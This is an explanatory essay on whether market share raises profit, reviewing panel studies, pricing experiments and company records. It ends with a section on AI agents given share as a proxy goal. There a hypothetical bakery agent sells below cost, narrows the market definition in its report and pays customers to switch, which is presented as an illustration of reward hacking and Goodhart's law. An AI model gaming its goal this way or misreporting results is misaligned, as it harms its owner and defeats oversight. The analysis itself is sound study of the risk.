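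Sales affect both revenue share and profit, so Bhattacharya and colleagues tested for an overlap between the two. They point out that share and sales revenue had a correlation of only 0.14 in their sample. That figure mostly reflects differences between firms, since a large company may have a small share of an enormous market. A model with firm effects instead uses changes within each firm over time, and a firm's share rises whenever its sales grow faster than the market's. Their second check addresses the problem better. They replaced share with the firm's rank in its market and controlled for sales revenue, and the results stayed much the same.

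### Dividing the effect among three channels

Bhattacharya and colleagues then measured three channels through which economists had suggested that market share could raise profit. They measured perceived quality by consumers' ratings of each firm's brands, and efficiency by comparing each firm's operating expenses and sales with those of the most efficient firm in its industry. They measured market power by the profit a firm earned beyond what its costs would predict.

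They estimated how share affected each channel a year later and how each channel affected profit, holding share constant. A channel's contribution is roughly the product of these two effects. The last row of the table gives the part of the total that the three channels do not explain.

| Channel | Effect of share on channel | Effect of channel on profit | Part of the total elasticity of 0.137 |
|---|---|---|---|
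| Market power | 0.230 | 0.302 | 0.067 |
| Perceived quality | 0.141 | 0.274 | 0.036 |
| Efficiency | 0.024 (not significant) | 0.129 | 0.003 |
| None of the three | | | 0.031 (not significant) |

Market power thus accounts for about half of the total effect and perceived quality for about a quarter. The paper's own figures of 63% and 34% are higher because they are percentages of only the part of the effect that the three channels explain.

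Efficient firms earned more, but a firm's efficiency depended mainly on its total assets and hardly at all on its market share. This fits the point that economies of scale depend on output rather than market share. Higher market share was, however, associated with greater efficiency in young firms, as Bhattacharya and colleagues had expected, and in service firms other than banks.

The finding about services seems to contradict the 2018 meta-analysis, in which share mattered more for manufacturers. But 92% of the service firms in its sample were banks, so its pooled figure for services mostly reflects banks rather than businesses such as restaurant chains. When Bhattacharya and colleagues examined only banks over the same period, they reproduced the earlier result. Among banks, a larger share went with lower efficiency.

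### How the market-power measure affects the split

The measure of market power is itself calculated from profit. In each industry, Bhattacharya and colleagues fitted a line relating the logarithm of net income to the logarithm of variable costs, both divided by total assets. A firm's market power was its residual, or how far its profit lay above or below that line.

Suppose two bakeries have the same assets and the same variable costs of $360,000, but one earns $60,000 and the other $30,000. The first will have the larger residual, whatever the reason it earns more. Its customers might have no other supplier, which would be market power in the usual sense, but it might also have better bread, pay less interest on its loans or have had a lucky year.

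Net income is also the outcome the study is trying to explain. A regression of next year's residual on share therefore largely measures again how share predicts profit. This year's residual, in turn, may predict next year's profit partly because good years tend to follow good years. The firm effects remove permanent advantages, but a good spell lasting a few years would still link one year's residual to the next year's profit.

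If share raised profit only by letting firms borrow at lower interest rates, the analysis would still attribute the gain to market power, because interest is not among the variable costs and a lower interest bill would increase the residual. Controlling for the residual would also make the remaining effect of share look small, as it does in the table. Other sources of profit almost certainly enter the residual, and if they do, the split exaggerates the role of market power.

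The study's own data also suggest this, since the market-power measure has a correlation across firms of 0.35 with perceived quality but only 0.13 with market share. Some of what the table attributes to market power may well be the higher price that customers willingly pay for a better product. *Pricing Power* (Rego, 2022), a working paper co-written by one of the three researchers, suggests that marketing academics may have neglected the subject partly because they lack validated measures. It examines two alternative measures, one based on how sales respond to price and the other on profit margins compared with the industry's. The second would have much the same problem as the residual.

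This criticism does not affect the total elasticity of 0.137, which Bhattacharya and colleagues estimated without the market-power measure. It also does not rule out market power as a channel. They found that share was more valuable in industries where customers stayed with suppliers more than their satisfaction would explain, which they took as a sign of high switching costs. This measure comes from customer surveys instead of company accounts, so the result supports the market-power explanation without relying on the residual. However, share also had a stronger effect on perceived quality in those industries.

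The result for perceived quality is firmer in one respect, because consumers supplied the ratings, whereas PIMS had relied on managers to rate their own products. But better ratings after a rise in share do not show that customers took popularity as evidence of quality. As more customers tried the product, they may have noticed that it had improved.

### Niche firms and firms that cut prices

According to the abstract of the 2022 paper, market share "negatively predicts profit" when a firm serves a niche or when it buys share. To identify niche firms, Bhattacharya and colleagues counted words about specialisation in annual reports and kept only firms with a single brand. They classed a firm as buying share in any year when its average price fell and its share rose. This happened in fewer than 7% of the annual observations.

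In the model that includes both conditions, the basic elasticity is 0.058. Each unit on the scale of niche focus lowers it by 0.115, so the total effect for a niche firm with a score of 1 is −0.057, and it becomes more negative as the score rises. Lower perceived quality accounts for a little under half of the decline, much more than market power or efficiency. For example, a sourdough bakery that starts to supply ordinary sliced bread to supermarkets may gain share of the whole bread market while its original customers come to think less of it. Bhattacharya and colleagues advise niche firms to ignore market share or to measure it only within their niche.

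For firms buying share, the model lowers the elasticity by only 0.036, to 0.022, which is still positive. For service firms buying share, it adds 0.063, which brings the elasticity to 0.085. The paper does not give a standard error for either total, and 0.022 may not differ from zero, but the figures do not support the statement that the relationship is negative for firms buying share.

In the model, when a firm cuts its prices, the effect of share on market power falls from 0.091 to 0.044 and its effect on efficiency falls from 0.034 to almost zero. The paper also describes these changes as reversals, although neither effect becomes negative.

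These coefficients also describe only how the level of a firm's share relates to its profit in the years when it cut prices and grew, not whether cutting prices to gain share is profitable. The model's separate coefficient for being in such a year was slightly positive and not significant. A firm's average price can fall for many reasons. A manufacturer whose components have become cheaper may cut its prices, win customers and earn more, like the weaker firm in the two-firm example when its unit cost fell. Bhattacharya and colleagues' test therefore mixes firms that gave up margin to grow with firms whose costs had fallen, though their conclusion that buying share is not profitable may be right.

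The small size of the estimated gain is a better reason for managers to be cautious. For firms selling products to consumers, Bhattacharya and colleagues estimate that raising the average share by 1%, from 6.80% to 6.87%, adds about $1 million to annual profit. The average firm in the full sample, with sales of $3.9 billion, would give up more than $1 million in revenue from its existing sales if it lowered all its prices by 0.03%.

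They also tested whether an excessive focus on rivals explains the link between share and profit, measuring that focus by the words about competitors in annual reports. Firms that wrote more about competitors tended to have larger shares, but accounting for this hardly changed the relationship between share and profit. The focus could still be harmful, because it could reduce profit at every level of share without changing the slope. Annual reports are written for shareholders, so they are also weak evidence of what managers pursue, which experiments can test more directly.

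### Revenue share and unit share

The elasticity of profit was 0.151 when Bhattacharya and colleagues measured market share by revenue, but 0.009 and not significant when they measured it by units. The unit data covered fewer years, but they got the same result for revenue share when they used only observations that had both measures.

One reason is that revenue share depends partly on the firm's price. Suppose the bakery that sells 80,000 loaves at $5 improves its bread at no extra cost, raises its price to $5.50 and keeps the same customers. Its share by revenue rises from 20% to 21.6% and its profit from $30,000 to $70,000, while its share by loaves stays at 16%. A study of such bakeries would find that revenue share predicts profit but unit share doesn't, even though none of the bakeries had gained customers.

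The unit-share result is therefore a problem for several explanations based on share itself. The experience curve depends on how many units a firm makes, and popularity depends on how many people buy from it. If these channels were strong, unit share should predict profit at least weakly. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that unit share had small positive effects on market power and efficiency, but that its negative effect on perceived quality outweighed them. They suggest that a product can lose its appeal when it becomes too common.

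The contrast may be partly due to poor measurement. A carmaker's unit share counts a small hatchback and a luxury saloon as one vehicle each, so it can change a lot when the mix of models changes. This noise pushes an estimate towards zero, especially in a model that relies on changes within firms. Even so, the result is a reason not to interpret 0.137 as the gain from winning more customers at the same price.

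Bhattacharya and colleagues also recommend measuring a firm's revenue share relative to that of the leader or the three largest firms, because this gave larger elasticities (0.222 and 0.392, respectively). However, the models with relative share explained less of the variation in profit (52%) than the model with ordinary revenue share (59%).

### Digital firms

Sklenarz, Edeling and colleagues (2024), in *Does bigger still mean better?*, followed a larger sample, 824 American firms, over 25 years. They searched the firms' financial statements for words about digital technology and found that market share had a weaker effect on profitability in firms that used more of them. Two of the four researchers, Edeling and Himme, also wrote the 2018 meta-analysis, so the study is not an independent check on it. The study also addresses a different question from the 2022 paper, so that paper's division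 of the effect among three channels still depends on one sample.

Himme argues in *Decoding the Digital Shift* that digital technology has weakened all three channels. A small firm can rent software that only large companies could once afford, reach suppliers and customers anywhere, and rely on online reviews to show its product is good.

*Did digital kill the market share stars?* (Gambrill, 2024) takes profit figures from the researchers' own summary, and these are less clear-cut. In 2018, among the less digital firms, those with large shares made a profit of about 5% while those with small shares lost 10%, a gap of 15 points. Among the more digital firms, those with large shares made 6% to 7% and those with small shares lost 5%, still a gap of 11 or 12 points. In 2010, small digital firms had been only one or two points behind their largest competitors, so their disadvantage had grown again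 by 2018. The figures are simple averages, and many of the small digital firms were probably young companies spending heavily to grow.

*Does market share still matter?* (Wichmann, Edeling and colleagues, 2024) reports that digital technology can strengthen the effect of market share for large firms that create platforms connecting two groups of users, such as buyers and sellers. Himme, by contrast, stresses that size does not guarantee success even in platform markets, because platforms can differ and people can use several at once.

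## Experiments and company records on pursuing market share

A bakery may have 40% of its market because its owner set out to win that much, or because she tried to earn as much as she could and people liked her bread. Most research on share and profit records the share but not the owner's aim, so it cannot show what happens when a manager is told to pursue share. That manager may cut prices or advertise too much, even in a market where a large share is worth having.

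Armstrong and Collopy (1996), in *Competitor Orientation*, compared the goal of earning the most profit for the firm with competitor-oriented objectives, which are goals of doing well relative to rivals, such as gaining market share. They studied objectives rather than strategies. Even a manager who cares only about profit has to work out how rivals will respond to a price cut.

In 1992, Armstrong and Collopy asked 102 marketing teachers and students how making higher market share a firm's primary goal would affect its long-term profits; 57% expected higher profits and 27% expected lower ones. Executives publicly disagreed about pursuing share. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Are U.S. Managers Superstitious about Market Share?*, Ford's chief executive was aiming for 30% of the American car market in 1995, while the president of Chrysler asked what value there was in being big.

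### Choosing a price with and without a rival in view

Armstrong and Collopy ran their experiments between 1986 and 1995 with 1,016 people, most of them MBA students with work experience. In the basic version, each subject played the marketing manager of Big Guys, Inc. and chose a low or a high price for a new product. A written description gave the company's five-year profit as $40 million at the low price and $80 million at the high price.

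Armstrong and Collopy assigned the versions at random. Some subjects received no further information, while others also learned what a competitor, Other Guys, Inc., would earn. In the "harm" version, the low price would cause the rival a heavy loss. In the "beat" version, the rival would make a profit either way, but Big Guys would come out ahead only with the low price.

| Version | Own profit, low price | Rival's profit, low price | Own profit, high price | Rival's profit, high price | Subjects choosing the low price |
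|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival information | $40m | Not given | $80m | Not given | 14% of 65 |
| Harm | $40m | −$100m | $80m | $40m | 34% of 139 |
| Beat | $40m | $20m | $80m | $160m | 60% of 60 |

The low price costs the company $40 million in every version. In the harm version it widens the company's lead over its rival from $40 million to $140 million, and in the beat version it turns a deficit of $80 million into a lead of $20 million. The groups given these two versions chose the low price significantly more often than the group with no rival information. Six economics and finance professors who looked at both versions all said the high price would maximise profit.

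The subjects' written reasons fit the idea that they were thinking about the rival. Of the 107 who mentioned competitors, 83% had chosen the less profitable option. Among those who chose the high price, 78% discussed profits and fewer than 10% mentioned competitors. One subject, who had worked for an international consulting firm, wrote, "I would definitely pay to harm my competitors." Some said the company's objective was to increase its market share, although the description did not say so.

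### Were the subjects thinking of later profits?

One of the journal's reviewers objected that subjects might choose the low price in the hope that a rival losing $100 million would leave the market, allowing Big Guys to raise its price later. The beat version partly answers this objection, because the rival there stays profitable. Armstrong and Collopy also ran the experiment with profit figures covering 20 years. In that run, 12% of the 42 subjects without rival information chose the low price, compared with 45% of the 40 in the harm version and 30% of the 40 in the beat version.

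Many people therefore still gave up profit when there was little future profit to expect. But the figure for the beat version had halved, from 60% to 30%, and Armstrong and Collopy had no explanation. The fall is too large to put down to chance, and is what one would expect if some subjects with five-year forecasts had been counting on profits after year five. The figure for the harm version rose, but by an amount that chance could easily produce.

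Other subjects had to promote one of two managers who had run comparable but separate regions for five years, one with a high price and the other with a low price. The profits were the same as before, and subjects were told that all the competitors were still in business. In the harm version, 40% of 76 subjects promoted the manager with the lower profit, and in the beat version 51% of 69 did. When the record covered 20 years, 25% of 24 subjects did so in the harm version and 30% of 30 in the beat version.

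A final variation addressed the possibility that the low-price manager had built a more valuable business. The company was about to sell one of its two divisions, buyers had offered almost the same amount for each, and subjects chose which manager to keep. In the harm version, 52% of 87 subjects chose the less profitable manager, compared with 34% of 80 in the beat version.

Hope of later profits can't easily explain these answers. However, a decision about promotion gives people a new reason to compare a manager's profits with the rival's. In the beat version, one manager earned $40 million while the competitor earned $20 million, and the other earned $80 million while the competitor earned $160 million. If the second region was richer, the first manager may have been the more capable of the two. The description called the regions comparable, which should have ruled this out, but subjects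 used to judging managers against their competitors may still have judged them that way.

### Fixed payoffs and suggestive wording

Armstrong and Collopy told their subjects how much profit the low price would lose, so the experiment cannot show that low prices reduce profit. The PIMS researchers disagreed about whether customers won today bring enough profit later, but the subjects were given the answer. The experiment shows how many people will give up a stated profit to hurt or outdo a rival, but not how often managers face such a choice or how much it costs their firms.

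The choice was also hypothetical, so nobody lost money by choosing the low price. Armstrong and Collopy replied that laboratory results in management research tend to agree with field experiments, and that earlier studies had found that students and managers make similar decisions. They also cite a field study on the effect of information about rivals. In four American cities, publishing each food store's average prices hardly affected shoppers but led the stores to respond to one another, and prices fell by about 2%.

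The harm version differed from the basic one in its wording as well as in the rival's profits. Subjects read that their pricing strategy "should take into account this competitive force" and that the low price would cause the competition to suffer. Some of the rise from 14% to 34% may be a response to these hints. Armstrong and Collopy asked 84 subjects to guess the purpose of the study. Only ten guessed correctly, but Armstrong and Collopy accepted that this did not rule out an effect of the wording.

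They also tested whether business teaching makes people more competitive. Of 97 subjects who first read a passage recommending that firms cut prices to move down the experience curve faster than rivals, 59% chose the less profitable option, compared with 45% of the 137 who had not read it. A neutral description of the curve made no difference in one test, but in another, nine of 113 subjects switched to the low price after reading it and none switched away. However, someone who has just learned that extra volume lowers costs may reasonably suspect that the profit forecast leaves out some of the savings.

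Subjects with more management education also chose the less profitable option more often (55% of those with the most, compared with 38% of those with the least). This comparison is weaker than the others because Armstrong and Collopy could not assign education at random and had not balanced the versions across the groups. If the students with more education happened to receive the beat version more often, they would have chosen the low price more often even if education had no effect.

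### Later pricing experiments

Arnett and Hunt (2002), in *Competitive Irrationality*, told their subjects to imagine that they owned the firm. Earlier subjects had played employees, who might give up profit more readily because they would be spending somebody else's money. The 365 subjects, MBA and executive MBA students with at least three years of business experience, chose among four prices, and each higher price brought a higher profit. Armstrong and Green (2007), in *Competitor-oriented Objectives*, report that 56% sacrificed profit to harm the competitor. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because three of the four prices gave up some profit, so a subject choosing at random would be more likely to sacrifice profit.

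Arnett and Hunt mainly wanted to know who makes such choices. They found less of this behaviour among people who followed moral rules such as doing no harm, reasoned about morality at a more advanced level, cared about others' welfare, or believed that moral rules apply everywhere.

Brouthers, Lascu and Werner, in *Competitive Irrationality in Transitional Economies*, used the same scenario with 374 managers and business students in China, Slovakia and the United States. They scored each choice from 1 for the highest price to 4 for the lowest. Americans averaged 2.95, whatever their age. In China and Slovakia, the older half averaged 2.35 and the younger half 3.24. Brouthers and colleagues attributed this age gap to the moral teaching the older group had received under communism, but people who grew up decades apart differ in many other ways. Of the moral attitudes they measured, only concern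 for others predicted the choice with the other factors held equal, which confirmed only part of Arnett and Hunt's findings.

Participants in two of the countries also gave reasons for their choices. Every Slovak who chose the low price said they wanted to harm the competitor, but only 77% of the Americans who chose it gave that reason. The results also count the other Americans as "competitively irrational", although they may have misunderstood the task or expected something the scenario did not mention.

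Griffith and Rust (1997), in *The Price of Competitiveness in Competitive Pricing*, replaced the hypothetical choice with a game in which players' pay depended on their profits. As Armstrong and Green describe it, three players each set a price, and all three could make $20 if they charged $1.50. The price that would put a player furthest ahead of the others was $1.36. The MBA students who played tended to charge close to that, even though Griffith and Rust had told them to maximise profit. In games against other students, they made $7.19 on average.

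Low profit alone would not show that the players cared about beating each other, because players who cared only about their own profit might also earn little. The game was a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by undercutting the others but all lose if everyone does. The stronger evidence is that prices were close to $1.36 and that students earned less than computer strategies in matching positions. Griffith and Rust concluded that a firm that wants the most profit may have to accept that some or all of its competitors earn more.

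### Market share goals and rivalry

Armstrong and Collopy's experiment tested rivalry over profits. None of its options listed a market share, and nobody told the subjects to pursue share. Rivalry and a share goal often favor the same decision, but they can lead to very different ones.

In the earlier example of two firms with costs of $20 and $40, suppose the stronger firm keeps making 33.3 units. The weaker firm's profit is highest, at $178, when it makes 13.3. If its manager instead wants to maximize its profit minus the rival's, the best output is 30. The price then falls to $36.70 and the weaker firm loses $100, but the stronger firm's profit drops from $1,111 to $556, so the gap narrows from $933 to $656. A manager who wants only market share has no reason to stop at 30, because every further unit raises the firm's share.

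Keil, Reibstein and Wittink (2001), in *The Impact of Business Objectives and the Time Horizon of Performance Evaluation*, came closer to testing market share as a goal. They examined how share and profit objectives, and quarterly or yearly evaluation, affect pricing. Armstrong and Green report that 54 employees of multinational companies each set the price of one product competing with two others. The employees believed that classmates controlled the other products, but a computer did. Those told to maximise profit earned more than those asked only to do their best, who tried to raise their market share by pricing aggressively.

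This is good evidence that people tend to pursue market share when nobody gives them another goal, and that naming profit as the goal changes what they do. It is less surprising that people earn more profit when they know profit is the measure of success. Because the second group chose to pursue share, the comparison also does not show what effect an order to raise it would have had.

Abramson, Currim and Sarin (2005) isolated the effect of information about market share. Executive MBA students ran competing health-care plans for eight weekly rounds, with instructions to maximise total profit, which counted towards their grade. According to Armstrong and Green, students set lower prices when they could see their competitors' profits, and lower prices still when they could also see market shares. Since the students' goal stayed the same, a firm may get some of the effects of a share goal just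 by reporting share to its managers.

In *When it's good management to sacrifice market share*, Anterasian and Graham (1989) used a simulation to compare firms that were assigned a market share goal with firms that aimed for stability. Armstrong and Collopy report that the share goal reduced profit when demand went through cycles. In the 1950s, Morton Deutsch ran laboratory games in which two imaginary trucking companies had to share a road. Both companies earned less when the players were told to outdo each other than when each was told to do the best it could.

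### The companies Lanzillotti interviewed

Company records show actual profits but seldom show what the managers wanted. The economist Robert Lanzillotti learned the pricing goals of 20 large American corporations by interviewing officials at each for about a week between 1948 and 1951. A second round of interviews in 1956 and 1957 found these goals largely unchanged. The grocery chain A&P had named a larger market share as its main pricing goal as early as 1937.

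Armstrong and Collopy turned his descriptions into a scale from 1, for firms that sought only a high profit, to 11, for firms that sought only to increase their share. Firms with both kinds of goal fell in between. DuPont and General Electric scored 1, General Motors 4, US Steel 6, Sears 9 and A&P 11. They then compared each firm's score with its ROI, measured as after-tax income divided by total assets.

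The table gives the rank correlation between competitor orientation and ROI for each nine-year period. A value of −1 would mean that the most competitor-oriented firm had the lowest ROI, the next most competitor-oriented had the second lowest, and so on. The last two columns are simple averages of the firms' figures. Swift, a meat company, is missing from the last period.

| Period | Correlation of competitor orientation with ROI | Average ROI, four firms with only a profit goal | Average ROI, six firms with only a share goal |
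|---|---|---|---|
| 1938–1946 | −0.54 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1947–1955 | −0.43 | 10.9% | 7.8% |
| 1956–1964 | −0.37 | 9.6% | 6.2% |
| 1965–1973 | −0.43 | 6.3% | 5.0% |
| 1974–1982 | −0.45 | 6.7% | 2.5% |

Armstrong and Collopy also checked which firms had survived to 1994, counting a bankruptcy or a sale due to poor performance as a failure. All four firms with only a profit goal survived, while four of the six with only a share goal failed. Franke, Armstrong and Vaclavik later extended the records to 1997 and used return on equity and return on sales. Every correlation was again negative, from −0.28 to −0.73. These further results cover the same companies, so they add little independent evidence.

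### Other explanations for the difference in returns

Struggling firms might turn to market share as a remedy, so low profit could cause the goal. Armstrong and Collopy answered this objection with figures for 1938 to 1946. If firms had changed their goals because they were doing badly in the mid-1950s, the correlation between goals and profits should be weak in the earlier years, but it was stronger then than in any later period. This counts against a recent change of goal. It also means the firms already differed in profitability before Lanzillotti's first interview, as they would if some had been in better industries all along.

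Industry is an obvious alternative explanation for the differences among the firms, though Armstrong and Collopy wrote that they could not think of one. The firms with only a profit goal made chemicals, electrical equipment and aluminium, while those with only a share goal included a grocer, a meat packer, a can maker and a steel company. The study compared their returns without adjusting for what was normal in each industry.

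A few of the 20 firms were in the same business, and the pattern is less regular among them. National Steel, at 11 on the scale, had a higher ROI than US Steel, at 6, in three of the five periods, the same ROI in one and a lower one in the last. A&P had a higher ROI than Kroger, a grocer with a lower score, in two periods and a lower one in three. Among the oil companies, Gulf, at 10, had a lower ROI than Standard Oil of New Jersey, at 6, in four periods, but a higher one than Standard Oil of Indiana, at 8, in three. These comparisons are too few to show that goals had no effect, but they suggest that much of the correlation came from differences between industries.

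The scale itself may have added to the correlation. Armstrong and Collopy gave firms a lower score for competitor orientation if they had a "high" profit goal, which meant either maximising profit or a target of at least 15% after tax. A company is more likely to set a 15% target if its business can earn that much. Firms in profitable industries would then score low even if goals made no difference to their returns.

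Coder bias is a smaller worry. Armstrong coded the firms himself, but the second coder used a copy of Lanzillotti's article that omitted the information on profitability and market share, and their scores correlated at 0.96.

The survival result depends on very few firms. By chance, all four failures would fall among the six share-only firms about 7% of the time. One of the four was Gulf, which Chevron bought in the mid-1980s. Yet Gulf's average ROI from 1974 to 1982 was 6.3%, higher than that of Alcoa, which counted as a survivor. Counting Gulf as a survivor would raise the probability to about 17%. The comparison also leaves out the firms in the middle of the scale, including Johns Manville, which filed for bankruptcy, and International Harvester, which sold most of its assets.

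### Sacrificing share in a boom, and six brewers

Anterasian and Graham also studied 42 actual businesses from the FTC's data, in eight manufacturing industries that went through a boom and a bust between 1974 and 1977. Those that gave up market share during the 1974 boom made higher profits in the downturn. Armstrong and Collopy describe this as a comparison between firms in the same industry, so it avoids the main weakness of the Lanzillotti study.

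A bakery could see the same result. Suppose restaurants in its town buy 700,000 loaves in one exceptional year instead of the usual 500,000. To keep its 16% share, the bakery would have to bake 112,000 loaves instead of 80,000, which might require a second oven. If it keeps baking 80,000, its share falls to about 11% that year, but it regains its old share when demand returns to normal and doesn't have to pay for an idle oven.

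In an MIT Sloan Management Review article, Anterasian, Graham and Bruce Money use this difference between markets to explain when a market share goal is misleading. Demand for soft drinks is steady, so for Pepsi a focus on share amounts to a focus on sales. Demand for cars and aircraft is volatile, so Ford or Boeing can gain share while its sales fall. If a market shrinks by 30% and a firm's share rises from 20% to 25%, the firm sells 12.5% less than before.

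But Anterasian and Graham had records of changes in share, not of managers' aims. Some of the businesses that lost share in 1974 may have done so deliberately. Others may have had no spare capacity, perhaps because their products were already selling well at good prices. The four years also cover only one business cycle, which included an unusually severe recession.

Cynthia Montgomery and Birger Wernerfelt (1991) used stock prices to judge whether gaining market share was worth the cost. They followed six large American brewers from 1969 to 1979, when market shares changed greatly. Armstrong and Collopy quote their conclusion that gains in share went with "the destruction, rather than the creation, of firm value". Stock returns can reflect expected profits that one year's ROI misses, because investors will pay more for a brewer's stock now if they expect its new customers to bring profit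 later. The result suggests that the brewers paid more for market share than it was worth to their owners, as can happen when several firms bid for the same customers. The study covers one industry in one decade, and again the firms' goals are unknown.

### General Electric

When Armstrong asked colleagues for evidence in favour of share objectives, they offered only examples, such as General Electric. The company had scored 1 on the scale for its profit goal in the 1950s. In December 1981, its chief executive, Jack Welch, announced that it should be number one or number two in each of its businesses. Armstrong and Collopy calculated that its ROI averaged 7.5% in the decade before this change and 6.0% in the decade after.

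Armstrong and Green use these figures to call the success story suspect. The figures do weaken it, but they don't show that the goal of being number one or two reduced profit. Armstrong and Collopy noted that General Electric had also cut staff, decentralised and faced many other changes over the two decades. A company's ROI may also fall because it has moved into businesses that need more assets for each dollar of income. Being number one or two is an unusual share goal, since a company can meet it by selling its weaker businesses without winning any customers.

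### The claim that no evidence points the other way

Armstrong wrote in *Market Share Superstition* (1996), a letter published soon after the experiments, that there was "no contradictory evidence" on market-share objectives. He and Green repeated the argument in their 2007 review, which added 12 studies. One of the more relevant is Rodney Shrader's 2001 analysis of 176 foreign market entries by 70 young American technology firms. Two researchers read the prospectus each firm issued when it first sold shares to the public, and scored the firm's ambition from "minor player" to "industry leader". The more ambitious firms earned lower returns on sales over three years, other factors being equal. Three years may be too short to judge a firm that planned to spend heavily first and profit later.

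Several of the other studies did not measure objectives well. Four used versions of a questionnaire that asks whether salespeople share information about competitors and whether the business responds quickly to competitors' actions. Armstrong and Green admit that most of these items describe sensible strategies for any business. Counting words about competitors in annual reports has a similar problem. Armstrong and Green count three of the four studies as showing a negative relationship with performance, but one of the three measured new products instead of profit. The fourth, by John Dawes, found a positive relationship.

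Armstrong and Green also describe a 1991 management game in which 51 students ran 21 firms in four identical industries. Firms in the industry with the most competitive managers ended with an average value of $21.7 million, compared with $31.6 million to $33.8 million in the other three. They call this a strong effect, but the evidence for it comes almost entirely from one industry. If competitiveness had no effect, a pattern at least this strong would still appear across the four industries about one time in six.

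Economic theory also allows for cases in which pursuing share raises profit. In the two-firm example, the weaker firm earned more when it committed to a 40% share and the stronger firm gave way. A well-publicised share target might make a real competitor give way too. Armstrong and Collopy's pricing experiment could not have detected this benefit, because the rival in it made no decisions.

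## Market share as a goal for an AI agent

Many of the business students in the pricing experiments gave up profit to outdo a rival without being told to. An owner could explicitly tell an AI agent, a program that chooses and carries out its own actions, to raise market share. If she justified this by the correlation between share and return, she would be relying on data from firms whose managers mostly had several aims and stayed within ordinary business practice. An agent that looks for whatever raises share most may do things those managers never tried.

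### How acting on a proxy can break a correlation

The owner wants profit but gives the agent market share as its goal, so share is a proxy for profit. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, choosing the highest value of a proxy also selects for whatever else raises it. If share and profitability have a correlation of 0.4, a bakery whose share is two standard deviations above average will typically be only 0.8 standard deviations above average in profitability. The extremal variant occurs when the proxy moves outside the range of the original data, as when a bakery reaches a 90% share but no bakery in the data had more than 60%. In the adversarial variant, someone with different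 aims exploits the proxy.

The causal variant matters most for market share. In this variant, an action changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three forms, which differ in where the action falls in the causal chain.

An agent may act on a common cause of share and profit, such as the quality of the bread. If it improves the bread, both rise, as the owner wants. But once the bread is as good as it can be, any remaining differences in share come from other things, and pursuing those may bring little profit. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills. Scores on two tests may both improve, but one score then becomes a poorer guide to the other.

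An agent may also try to raise profit by gaining market share when the two are correlated because profitable firms gain share. Suppose profitable bakeries tend to buy a second van, which lets them serve more restaurants. An agent that borrows money to buy a van will gain the restaurants, but not the higher profits that let other bakeries buy theirs.

Or the agent may change the measure and nothing else, like a teacher who alters the grades.

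This can happen even if the owner knows that good bread explains most of the correlation, because she may still give the agent a goal that it can meet in other ways. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of delegation failure a "cobra effect", after a story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The agent moves the measure through a factor that nobody had noticed, because that factor had never varied before. Manheim argues in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* that causal mistakes by AI agents are a harder problem than people usually appreciate.

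In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak if pushing a proxy too far is merely useless for the true goal, and strong if it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap between proxy and goal is extreme. If every way of gaining a point of market share cost roughly what it brought in, an agent pursuing share would waste effort. But an agent searching for the largest gain in share is likely to find the few ways, if they exist, that gain a great deal of it at an enormous loss.

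### Three ways for a bakery's agent to gain share

Suppose the owner of the bakery in the earlier examples lets an agent set prices, sign contracts and write the monthly report, and tells it to maximise market share. The bakery sells 80,000 loaves a year at $5 for a profit of $30,000, and has 16% of the market by loaves and 20% by revenue. Each extra loaf costs $3, and fixed costs are $130,000.

The agent can start by cutting the price. At $4.50 the bakery sells 100,000 loaves and earns $20,000, as before. Suppose every further cut of 50 cents sells another 20,000 loaves, each extra loaf still costs $3 and rivals keep their prices. If the owner measures share in loaves, a measure that hardly predicted profit in the 2022 panel study, the agent gets the highest share by giving the bread away. The bakery then supplies 280,000 loaves, or 56% of the market, and loses $970,000 a year.

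If she measures share by revenue, free loaves add nothing to it. The agent's best price is then about $2.80, still below the cost of a loaf. The bakery's share of revenue rises from 20% to 27%, and it loses about $164,000 a year. Like the weaker firm in the two-firm example, it has gained share in a way that destroys profit. A temporary loss could be worth accepting if the new customers stayed when the price went back up, but an agent whose only goal is share has no reason to find out whether they would.

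A cheaper method is to define the market more narrowly. The bakery has 60% of the restaurants' spending on sourdough, so the agent can report 60% instead of 20% without selling another loaf. If the owner notices and insists that the market include every kind of bread the bakery sells, the agent can comply by stopping sales of everything but sourdough. The other kinds bring in $100,000 a year from 20,000 loaves, and $40,000 of that is left after the cost of the loaves. Without them, the reported share is again 60% and meets the owner's definition, but the bakery's $30,000 profit becomes a $10,000 loss.

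The agent can also pay restaurants to switch to the bakery. Suppose a restaurant that takes 500 loaves a year brings in $1,000 of annual profit, and the agent offers $2,500 to any restaurant that switches. If 40 accept, the bakery gains 4 percentage points of market share, measured in loaves, at a cost of $100,000. At a 10% discount rate, the owner comes out about $33,000 ahead if 80% of these restaurants stay each year, and about $33,000 behind if only half do, though the initial gain in share is the same. The restaurants most willing to switch for a payment may also be the most likely to leave for another one.

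All three methods raise market share, which is the goal the agent was given, and a bakery could have used any of them before AI agents existed. Human managers mostly avoid the worst versions because they know why the owner wants market share.

### What the correlation can guarantee

The owner could restrict the agent to behaviour that resembles what bakeries have done. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, worked out how much protection this gives. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get a high score, called a reward. The designer has a true reward in mind but can only write down a proxy for it.

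The definition of reward hacking starts with a base policy, a familiar way of behaving such as how human drivers drive. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates positively (r > 0) with the true reward across the situations and decisions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. By this definition, an agent that raises share has hacked its reward if the bakery becomes less profitable than it was under ordinary management, but not if profit only falls short of the highest possible level.

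The definition leads to a lower limit on the true gain. Measure the proxy, P, and the goal, G, in standard deviations from their averages under past behaviour. The proxy then has a part that follows the goal and a part, Z, that is unrelated to it:

P = r × G + √(1 − r²) × Z

For the bakery, Z is the share that comes without profit. Under past behaviour Z has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Rearranging the equation and taking averages under the agent's behaviour gives:

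true gain = (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × average of Z) / r

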